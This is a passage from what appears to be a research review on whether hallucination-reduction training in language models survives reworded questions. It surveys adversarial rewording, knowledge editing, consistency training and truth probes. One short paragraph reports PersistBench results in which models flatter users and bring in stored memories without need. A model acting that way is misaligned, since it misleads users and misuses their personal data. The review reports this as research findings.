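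A human check on 150 examples suggests that such cases are a minority. Two annotators rejected 19% and 11% of the rewordings that the judge had accepted. They agreed with the judge fairly well on equivalence, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.68 and 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and more closely on hallucination, at 0.80 and 0.86. The annotators' agreement with each other on equivalence was only 0.63, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which rewordings are equivalent.

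### A model trained to reword questions

A search starts afresh for each question. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, instead trained a model to write difficult rewordings of factual questions. They started with Qwen2.5 3B and about 7,000 questions that it could answer correctly, and used GRPO in two stages:

1. The generator earned 1 point for a rewording that kept the meaning and up to 1 more for making it different from its other attempts.
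2. It then earned a further 1 or 2 points if the rewording made Qwen2.5 3B give a wrong answer. A rewording that changed the meaning or left the answer correct earned nothing.

The generator's instructions suggested tricks such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the rewordings are probably harder to follow than most people's questions.

Yu and colleagues tested the generator on models it had not trained against. The table shows results for SimpleQuestions, a set of 9,910 short questions about single facts. The error rates cover only questions each model answered correctly in their original wording. The last column shows how often at least one of five rewordings would cause an error if each had the error rate in the third column and errors were independent.

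| Model | Right on original | Wrong with one rewording | Wrong on at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.86% | 9.91% | 26.04% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.97% | 38.14% | 50.28% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.07% | 34.64% | 71.17% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.25% | 40.12% | 86.70% | 92% |

GPT-5 was much more robust to rewording than the other models. It also did well on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, where 6.2% of its correct answers failed with one rewording and 14.6% with the worst of five. But a model is still not reliable if it loses one in ten correct answers when someone rephrases the question.

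The generator's special training may matter less than it seems. When Qwen2.5 7B answered TruthfulQA with one rewording per question, the trained generator's rewordings caused errors on 45.5% of questions. Rewordings from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model given the same instructions but no special training, caused errors on 50.8%. With five rewordings per question, the two generators were about equal.

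Human reviewers found that 83% of the generator's rewordings kept the meaning, close to the 87% that the judge had accepted, though the reviewers and the judge may not have accepted the same rewordings. Rewordings that the judge rejects don't count as errors, so the single-rewording rates slightly understate how often valid rewordings cause errors.

### Why worst-case scores look so bad

A worst-case score counts a question as failed if any of several rewordings fails. If each rewording independently has a chance $p$ of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in $k$ rewordings is

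$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and five rewordings, this is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, so a model that answers 90% of rewordings correctly would fail 41% of questions in a worst-of-five test. With 20 rewordings, it would fail 88%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless we know how many rewordings the researchers tried.

The same arithmetic helps explain SECA's high baseline for Llama 3 8B. If each try has a 3.3% chance of failure, about 64% of questions will have at least one failure in 30 tries.

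GPT-5's worst-of-five rate was 26%, well below the 41% expected if errors were independent, so its errors must cluster on certain questions. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster more strongly, since going from one rewording to five added only 12 points. When a model got one rewording of a question wrong, it usually got others wrong too. The original wording of those questions may have been unusually easy, perhaps because the model had seen it in training, or the first correct answer may have been lucky.

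Luck matters because Yu and colleagues count errors only on questions that a model first got right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, however it is worded. Of the questions it gets right the first time, it will get 40% wrong on the next version. Yet its average score is 60% on both versions, because an equal number of wrong answers become right. An error rate on initially correct answers can therefore be high even if the wording gap is zero.

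At the settings that Sharma and colleagues list, the SECA-style search on closed models could also try up to 450 rewordings per question, whereas a user normally asks once. Searching this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but the average over ordinary rewordings is a better guide to what users will experience.

### Ordinary rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured that average. GPT-4.1-mini wrote neutral or stylistic variations of the questions that were not designed to cause errors. A judge and a separate entailment model checked them, and human annotators agreed that 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs had the same meaning.

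Average accuracy changed little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original questions and 37.4% across all versions. On TruthfulQA, its score fell from 76.3% to 73.7%. Across 13 models and four question sets, the change was usually under 5 points and never more than 7.3.

Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. For 30% of SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's answers to the different versions did not all get the same label. Qwen3 1.7B's score on TruthfulQA was the same whether the researchers used the original answers or the most common result across rewordings, but only because gains and losses cancelled out. The label changed for 23% of questions.

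*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026; a different Thakur from the one behind *DECLINECRAFT*) also reports this cancellation, with rewording helping models solve some problems they had originally missed. The researchers tested eight open models on mathematics and MMLU, using dozens of kinds of change, from politeness to rewriting the problem as code. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems as originally written, but only 38.2% under every rewording and 99.2% under at least one. On harder problems, the weaker Mistral 7B gained more than it lost, originally solving 9% and solving another 37.6% when they were reworded.

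These figures call for some caution. The average problem had about 20 rewordings, so worst-case scores were bound to be low. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers wrong, which suggests a good deal of instability unrelated to wording. Qwen3 8B scored only 48% on the original school mathematics problems, but 93% on a sample from the same collection in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have caused failures regardless of wording. Thakur and colleagues checked their results with different judge models but not with people.

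Wording affects answers beyond random variation. In an experiment in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered seven versions of each question five times each, with random sampling. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings, so random variation could account for over a third of the disagreement between wordings.

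Rewording can also increase hallucination when it is meant to help. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own rewordings of each SimpleQA question before answering. Correct answers became slightly more common for six of the models, which the researchers describe as an improvement, but wrong answers also became more common for six, sometimes by a large amount. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong ones from 48.3% to 76.3%, because it declined to answer far less often.

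### Does crude grading exaggerate the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from poor grading. Many earlier studies graded multiple-choice questions by checking which answer option the model gave the highest probability, without reading what it wrote. For open questions, they often looked for an exact phrase or counted overlapping words. Changing the prompt can change the form of a correct answer, and a rigid grading rule may then mark it wrong.

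Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the crude method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points. When a judge model read the answers, it fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is mathematically impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

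Rankings became more stable too. For four open models on the science questions, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from about 0.3 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes. On competition mathematics problems, the rule-based grader could recognise equivalent expressions and gave almost the same consistency as the judge (0.96 for both). The instability therefore comes from rigid grading, which a well-designed rule can avoid.

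This is a strong objection to the older studies, but a weaker one to the rewording tests above. Sharma and colleagues, Faghih and colleagues, and Thakur and colleagues all used judge models. Yu and colleagues used one for SimpleQuestions and TruthfulQA, but used exact matching for PopQA, another set of factual questions. SECA counted a wrong option only if GPT-4.1 also found fault with the explanation.

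The two lines of research also changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues' templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. A model could easily handle a change from "Select the correct answer" to "Choose the best option" and still fail when someone rephrases the question.

Their results also show that individual answers can change between templates. People graded answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and mixed for the rest. The figure for SimpleQA was higher, at 88%, but that test used GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues found gets only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right. Most of the 88% must therefore be questions it got wrong every time.

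Judge models give noisy verdicts, and a search can exploit their mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts only 1% of rewordings that change the meaning. If a search proposes 100 such rewordings, the checker will accept one on average, and that one may well produce a different answer. If it does, the search counts it as a success. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of closed models, the judge that guided the search also gave the final verdict on each answer, so the search could exploit its mistakes about faithfulness in the same way. The best safeguard would be for people to review every rewording that a search reports as successful.

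### Newer models

Evidence on models newer than GPT-5 is thin, and most of it concerns failures other than hallucination. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on logic questions reworded with, for example, double negation or the passive voice. GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original questions right, but its consistency across reformulations was 86.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy but a consistency of 60.3%, which rose to 85.4% when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.4's overall consistency, mostly because of questions with words such as "all" and "some".

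*PersistBench* (2026) is more reassuring. It tests whether models misuse stored memories of a user, for example by bringing them into unrelated conversations or using them to flatter. On paraphrased versions of 50 samples, GPT-5.2's rate of flattery stayed at 52%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate of bringing in irrelevant memories fell from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%. These are averages over a small sample, so they could hide changes in individual cases. Neither paper measures false answers to factual questions or unfaithful answers about a text, so newer models may be more or less robust on those.

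### What these tests can show about the cause

The rewording tests show that released models are fragile. GPT-5-chat was clearly less faithful to false passages under some rewordings, even after allowing for faulty rewordings and needless refusals. This supports the critics' most modest claim, that tuned models still fail on some rewordings.

The tests don't show that training against hallucination caused the fragility, because none of them compares a model with its untuned version on the same rewordings. Outside researchers can't make that comparison for GPT-5, because OpenAI has not released the untuned version. They could for many open models, but Sharma and colleagues tested only the versions tuned to follow instructions. Even a comparison with the untuned version would leave some doubt about the cause, because developers tune models for many purposes at once.

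The pattern in these tests could also arise without any training against hallucination. A benchmark's original questions may have been in a model's pretraining data, making the model unusually accurate on their exact wording. A model may also have learned a fact only partly, so that it retrieves the fact with some phrasings but not others.

Some evidence even suggests that fine-tuning usually helps. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and measured how much small changes to a prompt altered the way its parts combine to affect the output. Supervised fine-tuning was one of four factors that reduced this sensitivity, along with larger size, worked examples in the prompt and a dense architecture (one that uses all its weights for every word). The study looked at fine-tuning in general, so training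 against hallucination could still increase it. To find out, researchers need to train a model themselves and test it on reworded questions before and after, as Yu and colleagues did in a small trial with their generator's rewordings.

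## Before-and-after experiments with reworded questions

The most direct way to tell whether training overfitted to wording is to test one model on the same reworded questions before and after training. The model's size, pretraining data and the difficulty of the rewordings stay the same, and only the weights change.

A brief literature search found no study that runs this experiment on a standard factuality or faithfulness method such as Mask-DPO, Context-DPO or CANOE. One may exist, but the critics' main claim still seems not to have been tested directly.

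Two kinds of experiment come close to testing whether training against hallucination holds up when questions are reworded. In knowledge editing, researchers correct a model's answer about one fact and then reword the question. In the other kind, researchers train a model specifically to handle rewordings and check whether it improves. In both, they edited or trained only open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

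### Correcting one fact at a time

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the Huang who led the hallucination survey) built the HalluEditBench benchmark in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions and asked them of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model got more than 12,000 wrong, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 of those errors per model to correct.

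Llama 3 8B, for example, named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, when the right answer is El Cerro del Aripo. After the edit, the researchers repeated the original question and asked about the same fact in other ways:

- a rewording ("What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago?")
- two yes-or-no questions, one naming the right hill and one the wrong hill
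- a multiple-choice question
- a reversed question ("Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?")

Only the first of these is strictly a rewording, because the others change the format or the correct answer. The researchers call performance on all five "generalization". They tested seven editing methods, which the table ranks by how often they corrected the answer to the original question. The ranking was broadly the same across the three models.

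| Method | How it works | Effect on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Stores corrections outside the weights and applies one when a prompt looks similar | Worse than before editing on every type |
| ICE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | The only clear improvement |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | Slight at best, and worse on some types |
| ROME | Rewrites part of one layer where the model recalls the fact | Slight at best |
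| MEMIT | Does the same across several layers | Slight at best |
| FT-M | Fine-tunes one layer on the new answer | Slight at best |
| FT-L | Fine-tunes one layer and limits how far its weights can move | Slight at best, and worse on some types |

GRACE corrected the original question most often but did worst on the others. Its scores on those fell below their level before editing, so it must have made some right answers wrong. If its corrections had only failed to trigger, the scores would not have changed. ICE did best overall, but it doesn't change the weights and needs someone to supply the right fact each time.

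The design somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The researchers chose original questions that each model got wrong, so every model started at 0% on them. But the models already got some of the other versions right, which left fewer errors there for an edit to correct.

An edit supplies one fact, usually in one wording, and has to override an old answer, whereas training with DPO or a reward for refusing uses thousands of prompts and mostly aims to change how a model uses the knowledge it has. Editing is closer to teaching new facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li found hard to do from a single wording. The editing results show that changing a model's weights can fix its answer to one form of a question but not to others, but they probably overstate the risk for methods that train on many different prompts.

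### How well edits survive a rewording

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report separate scores for reworded questions. They built a test called QAEdit from three collections of factual questions. One entry pairs "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the rewording "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" They made one edit at a time, using only questions that the unedited model got wrong.

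They scored the answers using two methods. The older method supplies the correct answer's earlier words as the model writes, so a model given "Horacio" only has to add "Coppola". It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. In the more realistic method, the model writes its whole answer unaided and a judge model grades it.

Averaged over all methods and models, scores on the original and reworded questions were 95.6% and 77.9% under the older scoring, and 38.9% and 35.1% under the realistic scoring. The table shows the realistic scores for the original and then the reworded questions. It also includes MEND, which uses a trained network to predict the change in weights, and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory.

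| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% → 56.0% | 56.2% → 50.3% | 56.0% → 57.6% |
| ROME | 58.5% → 41.1% | 55.5% → 43.5% | 69.1% → 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% → 45.0% | 56.3% → 48.5% | 64.9% → 56.6% |
| MEND | 33.3% → 32.8% | 54.4% → 51.6% | – |
| WISE | 21.6% → 12.2% | 2.4% → 6.4% | 12.1% → 13.8% |
| GRACE | 1.2% → 8.7% | 1.8% → 8.0% | 1.8% → 10.3% |

The average gap of about 4 points is misleadingly small because GRACE and WISE fail on nearly everything. According to Yang and colleagues, both tend to give the right answer and then add something false, which the older scoring cuts off. Without GRACE and WISE, the averages are 56% and 49%.

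GRACE's corrections probably didn't trigger on the rewordings, so its score of 8–10% there shows roughly how often the unedited models already got them right. Subtracting that score from the other methods' scores gives an estimate of how much of each gain survived. By this estimate, FT-M kept between 75% and 85% of its gain when the question was reworded, even though each edit used only one wording. ROME kept between 55% and 68%. FT-M is the closest of these methods to supervised fine-tuning, because it is ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer.

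Another comparison kept the question the same and only added context, such as task instructions, before it. Under the older scoring, GRACE's success on Llama 3 8B fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, while the other four methods lost between 5 and 7 points. GRACE depends on a prompt looking like the stored one, so adding text unrelated to the fact affects it much more.

Newer editing methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it, and results depend heavily on the test. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to each of three models, which then scored above 93% on rewordings. *HoReN* (2026) used the same method to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B on a different dataset, and the model scored 79.7% on the edited questions and 61.8% on the generalisation test. With HoReN's own method, which retrieves stored edits, the scores were 98.7% and 75.3%.

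Scoring probably explains part of the difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that earlier work, including the original AlphaEdit paper, counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model doesn't write the new answer. A reproduction would naturally use the same measure.

Editors also have to change the answer to every phrasing of a question without changing the answers to other questions. *ALOE* (2026) reports that GRACE activated on almost no rewordings. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings on Qwen3 8B, but its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 0.20 or lower, where 1 means no change. This conflict is smaller in training against hallucination, because developers want the effects to spread to other questions.

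### Training a model to restate the question

Developers can train a model directly on reworded questions. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one rewording of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both rewordings, with the answer options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got just one or two of the three versions right in every order. That left about 3,100 questions on general knowledge and 7,100 on mathematics, with 15% of each held back for the final test.

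The training used supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt told the model to restate the question in its own words, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer. Choi measured consistency with a score called XParaCon:

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{SD}_i\right)$$

Here $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three versions of question $i$, and $n$ is the number of questions. A model that gets two versions right in all eight orders and the third in only four has accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.5, and a standard deviation of about 0.24. The average standard deviation is $2^{-\text{XParaCon}}$, so it halves with each extra point of XParaCon.

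| Model and subject | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.22 → 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.924 → 2.316 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.728 → 2.617 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
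| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.489 → 4.856 | 0.04 → 0.03 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, and accuracy also improved in five. Llama became more consistent at mathematics, but its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, which Choi describes as a possible trade-off. Mistral became more accurate at mathematics but slightly less consistent.

XParaCon counts a model as perfectly consistent on a question if it gets all three versions wrong. This is why Mistral's XParaCon was well above Llama's before training, even though Mistral got only 34% of the mathematics answers right. A weak model's score can therefore fall as the model improves, because it starts getting some versions of a question right but not others.

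The benefit of training is uncertain, partly because the tuned models received the restate-and-check prompt in the final test as well, while the untuned models received an ordinary one. The prompt alone may account for some of the gain, as it did for Abstain-R1. Choi would have needed to give the untuned models the same prompt to rule this out.

The other problem is that Choi selected questions on which Llama 3.1 8B happened to be inconsistent, so its starting score was unusually low and almost any change to the model or prompt would probably have raised it. Llama did show the largest drop in spread on both subjects. On general knowledge, where the selection didn't target the other two models, the spread fell by only about 0.02 for Mistral and less than 0.01 for Qwen.

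Choi argues that training brought small models close to the consistency of much larger ones. But on general knowledge, all three tuned models still scored below the larger models in their own families. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 3.219, a spread of about 0.11. Qwen3 4B beat the 30-billion-parameter model in its family at mathematics, but it had already done so before the training.

### Training on difficult rewordings

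Yu and colleagues ran a trial more relevant to hallucination, because it used open factual questions. They took questions from the SimpleQuestions training set, used their generator to write difficult rewordings, and discarded any that a judge model flagged as changing the meaning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to give the correct answer to each rewording.

The researchers tested the model on new SimpleQuestions items and on PopQA, which they had not used in training. Four different models each wrote eight rewordings of every test question, and the researchers again kept only those that passed the meaning check.

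| Test questions and who reworded them | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Yu and colleagues' generator | 21.17% → 26.36% | 6.08% → 16.93% | 38.33% → 35.44% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.59% → 26.26% | 5.72% → 18.33% | 42.03% → 35.96% |
| SimpleQuestions, Qwen2.5 32B | 22.20% → 26.70% | 6.33% → 18.72% | 41.19% → 35.91% |
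| SimpleQuestions, Qwen3 8B | 24.53% → 27.42% | 10.84% → 19.11% | 40.76% → 35.90% |
| PopQA, Yu and colleagues' generator | 14.30% → 16.95% | 3.79% → 8.06% | 24.32% → 23.03% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.90% → 17.88% | 6.09% → 10.62% | 26.47% → 24.49% |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 16.70% → 18.06% | 7.87% → 11.14% | 26.16% → 24.06% |
| PopQA, Qwen3 8B | 17.09% → 18.70% | 9.24% → 12.87% | 24.52% → 23.03% |

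The share of questions that the model answered correctly in every wording rose in all eight rows. On SimpleQuestions, this share nearly tripled with the generator used in training and rose by 12 to 13 points with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 32B, so the model didn't just get used to one generator's style. The gains on PopQA were about a third as large, at 3 to 5 points, but they are encouraging because the questions and most of the generators were new.

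The last two columns also show changes in the unstable questions, which the model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others. With the original generator, their share on SimpleQuestions fell from 32.3% to 18.5%. The share answered correctly in every wording rose by 10.9 points, and the share answered wrongly in every wording rose by 2.9. With DeepSeek-V3's rewordings the result was less favourable, as these shares rose by 12.6 and 6.1 points.

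This is good evidence that training can make answers more stable, but weaker evidence that the rewordings were responsible, because the trial did not include a model trained on the same questions in their original wording. Ordinary training on SimpleQuestions might have taught the model what sort of answer the dataset expects, such as a country or a city, which would help with every phrasing. Including that comparison would also have tested the critics' charge fairly, by showing how much of the gain from training on one wording remains when the questions are reworded.

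Yu and colleagues counted right answers but didn't separate false answers from refusals. They also trained the model on every question, whether or not it could already answer it, and experiments such as *FLAME* suggest that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to give false answers. To tell whether tuning reduced hallucinations, a developer would need to know whether the model declined less often than before on the roughly three quarters of reworded questions that it still failed.

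### Simulating rewordings inside the model

Writing rewordings takes a lot of work, and nobody can write them all. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tried to simulate them by disturbing the model's internal state. They had noticed that the rewordings a model handles worst tend to produce internal states farther from the one produced by the original question, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

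Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), alternates between two steps. The first leaves the weights alone and looks for the largest disturbance $\delta$ that barely changes how well the model predicts the target answer:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

Here $J_0$ is the ordinary training loss on the answer, $J_\delta$ is the loss with the disturbance added at one layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The second step keeps the disturbance in place and adjusts the weights to lower $J_\delta$. Training also includes ordinary fine-tuning steps throughout.

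The limit on the loss is meant to keep the disturbances from changing a question's meaning. It assumes that a faithful rewording shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. But the rewordings that matter most do make the right answer less likely, and the limit excludes disturbances that have the same effect. Even so, removing the limit made the results worse, perhaps because the disturbances then destroyed the meaning.

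Fu and Barez tested LAP on 100 general requests, each with ten rewordings. The score is a win rate: how often a judge model prefers the response over GPT-4's answer to the original request.

| Model and training | Original wording | Average over rewordings | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.06% | 15.39% | 1.44% |
| Llama 3 8B, training on written rewordings as well | 11.47% | 13.75% | 1.77% |
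| Llama 3 8B, LAP | 12.56% | 15.48% | 1.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 7.85% | 12.62% | 0.01% |
| Mistral 7B, training on written rewordings as well | 9.67% | 12.38% | 1.64% |
| Mistral 7B, LAP | 11.05% | 14.05% | 1.59% |

The gains in the worst case are very small for a test with 100 requests. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, LAP's worst-case win rate was 4.98% instead of 1.99%, a difference several times larger than LAP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. LAP made a larger difference when the researchers added DPO afterwards. The average score over rewordings was then 31.5% with LAP and 24.6% without it, while the scores on the original wording were almost equal. If that result holds up on a larger test, it would suggest that preparing a model for rewordings helps later preference training carry over to them.

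None of these results measures hallucination directly. The closest is on TruthfulQA, where Llama scored 32.44% with either ordinary fine-tuning or LAP, and Mistral scored 33.90% with ordinary fine-tuning and 34.39% with LAP. LAP made no noticeable difference to truthfulness. The experiment compares only these two ways of training and has no scores for the untuned models.

### Stable knowledge or only stable answers

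A model can give the same answer to every rewording and still be wrong. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the share of SimpleQuestions items the model never answered correctly in any of their generator's rewordings rose from 61.7% to 64.6% after training. They conclude that the training made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer, rather than mainly adding knowledge. The figures fit that conclusion, since the gains came from questions the model had previously got right only some of the time.

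Stable correct answers would be enough to rebut the critics' charge. Showing that the model has really learned a fact requires stronger evidence, and the editing studies have tested this more thoroughly.

Liu and colleagues edited models with false statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (it is French) and then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one dataset of such invented facts, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after the ordinary wording and 69.4% of the time after "is not". When they instead edited the model with "is not English", it completed the plain statement with "English" 81.5% of the time. The edit seems to have linked the name to the language largely regardless of the words in between.

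They describe this as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. That overstates the result, because on one dataset MEMIT gave the new answer 77.5% of the time after the ordinary wording but only 6.2% after "is not". A negated sentence also isn't a rewording, and models may handle "is not" badly even without editing. Still, a model with this kind of link could pass many rewording tests, because most rewordings keep the name and ask for the same answer.

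Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed the task. Qwen2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the new statements with the new answer, but when asked whether the same statements were true or false, it called only 37.3% of them true.

HalluEditBench includes questions that depend on the corrected fact, such as the nationality of the person who founded Fiat. Putting the fact in the prompt slightly improved the models' answers to these questions, but the other kinds of edit mostly made them worse. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that training models to reason explicitly with the new information gave better results on both reworded questions and questions that combine several facts.

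Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep a corrected answer when challenged. They told each model that its answer was wrong and asked it to confirm the fact, up to ten times in a row. All the methods did badly on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the answers held almost steady after edits with ROME or MEMIT, which had helped little with the other forms of the question. Models corrected with ICE, the best method on those other forms, were among the most likely to give up the right answer.

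## Measurements inside the models

A model may answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another wrongly because it doesn't recognise the fact in the new wording, or because it recognises the fact and still gives a wrong answer. The answers alone can't distinguish these two cases, so some researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

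Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to match the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

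where $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the statement, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUC means that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

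### Truth is harder to read in unfamiliar text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes to statements blur the difference between true and false ones inside a model. They used ten open models and four sets of statements, one of simple facts and three built from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a science test called OpenBookQA. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, put them in the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish.

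The researchers measured the result in three ways: with a linear probe, a small neural network probe, and P(True), which uses the model's output instead of its activations. For P(True), the model is given a statement and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", and the score is the probability it assigns to "correct". The researchers both trained and tested the probes on altered statements, so a drop in AUC can't be explained by a probe having learned only the original wording.

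To put all the changes on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the statement's tokens, and $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to $u_i$ after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Text that resembles the training data should have a lower perplexity. The researchers checked this on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that versions with more common word sequences tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69).

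They then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. A more negative slope means that the separation between true and false statements shrinks faster as the text becomes less familiar. The table gives some of the slopes for the simple facts.

| Model | Neural network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
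| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| OLMo 7B, before instruction tuning | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B, after instruction tuning | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |

Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 by all three methods, and its AUC fell by all three. On MMLU its slope was much steeper, at −1.76 with the neural network probe. Keeping only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly didn't make the slope shallower. In that comparison, which covered more subjects, the slope was −0.67 for the correctly answered questions and −0.53 for the full set.

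The slopes are best used for rough comparisons. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1. They also describe Gemma 3 4B as the most robust model, yet its linear slope was exactly zero on all four sets, with no measurable error. The probe may never have worked on this model, since an AUC that is already near 0.5 can't fall much further.

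Few of the changes resemble a reworded question, though the Yoda word order comes closest. A typo usually doesn't change the meaning unless it is in a name or a date. Translation should keep the meaning, but it replaces nearly every word, and machine translation makes mistakes. Negation reverses the truth value, so it isn't a rewording. It didn't harm the probes that read activations, although it lowered the P(True) scores. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate reliably. Their results show sensitivity to odd-looking text, and ordinary rephrasing may do less damage.

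The two OLMo rows matter most for the critics' charge. With both probes, the slopes before and after instruction tuning differ by less than the margin of error, so the brittleness was there before the tuning. A model like this could fail on reworded questions even if its later training had not overfitted to anything. However, this is a single pair of models, and the tuning was general, not aimed at hallucination. The P(True) slope did become steeper, from −0.07 to −0.54, which might mean that tuning made the model's answers more fragile, or that the untuned model did so poorly on the P(True) prompt that its performance had little room to fall.

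Other probes give conflicting results on rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a probe for correct answers in Qwen2 7B that scored 0.998 on its training data and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The rewording only added openings such as "To be precise", so the test was easy.

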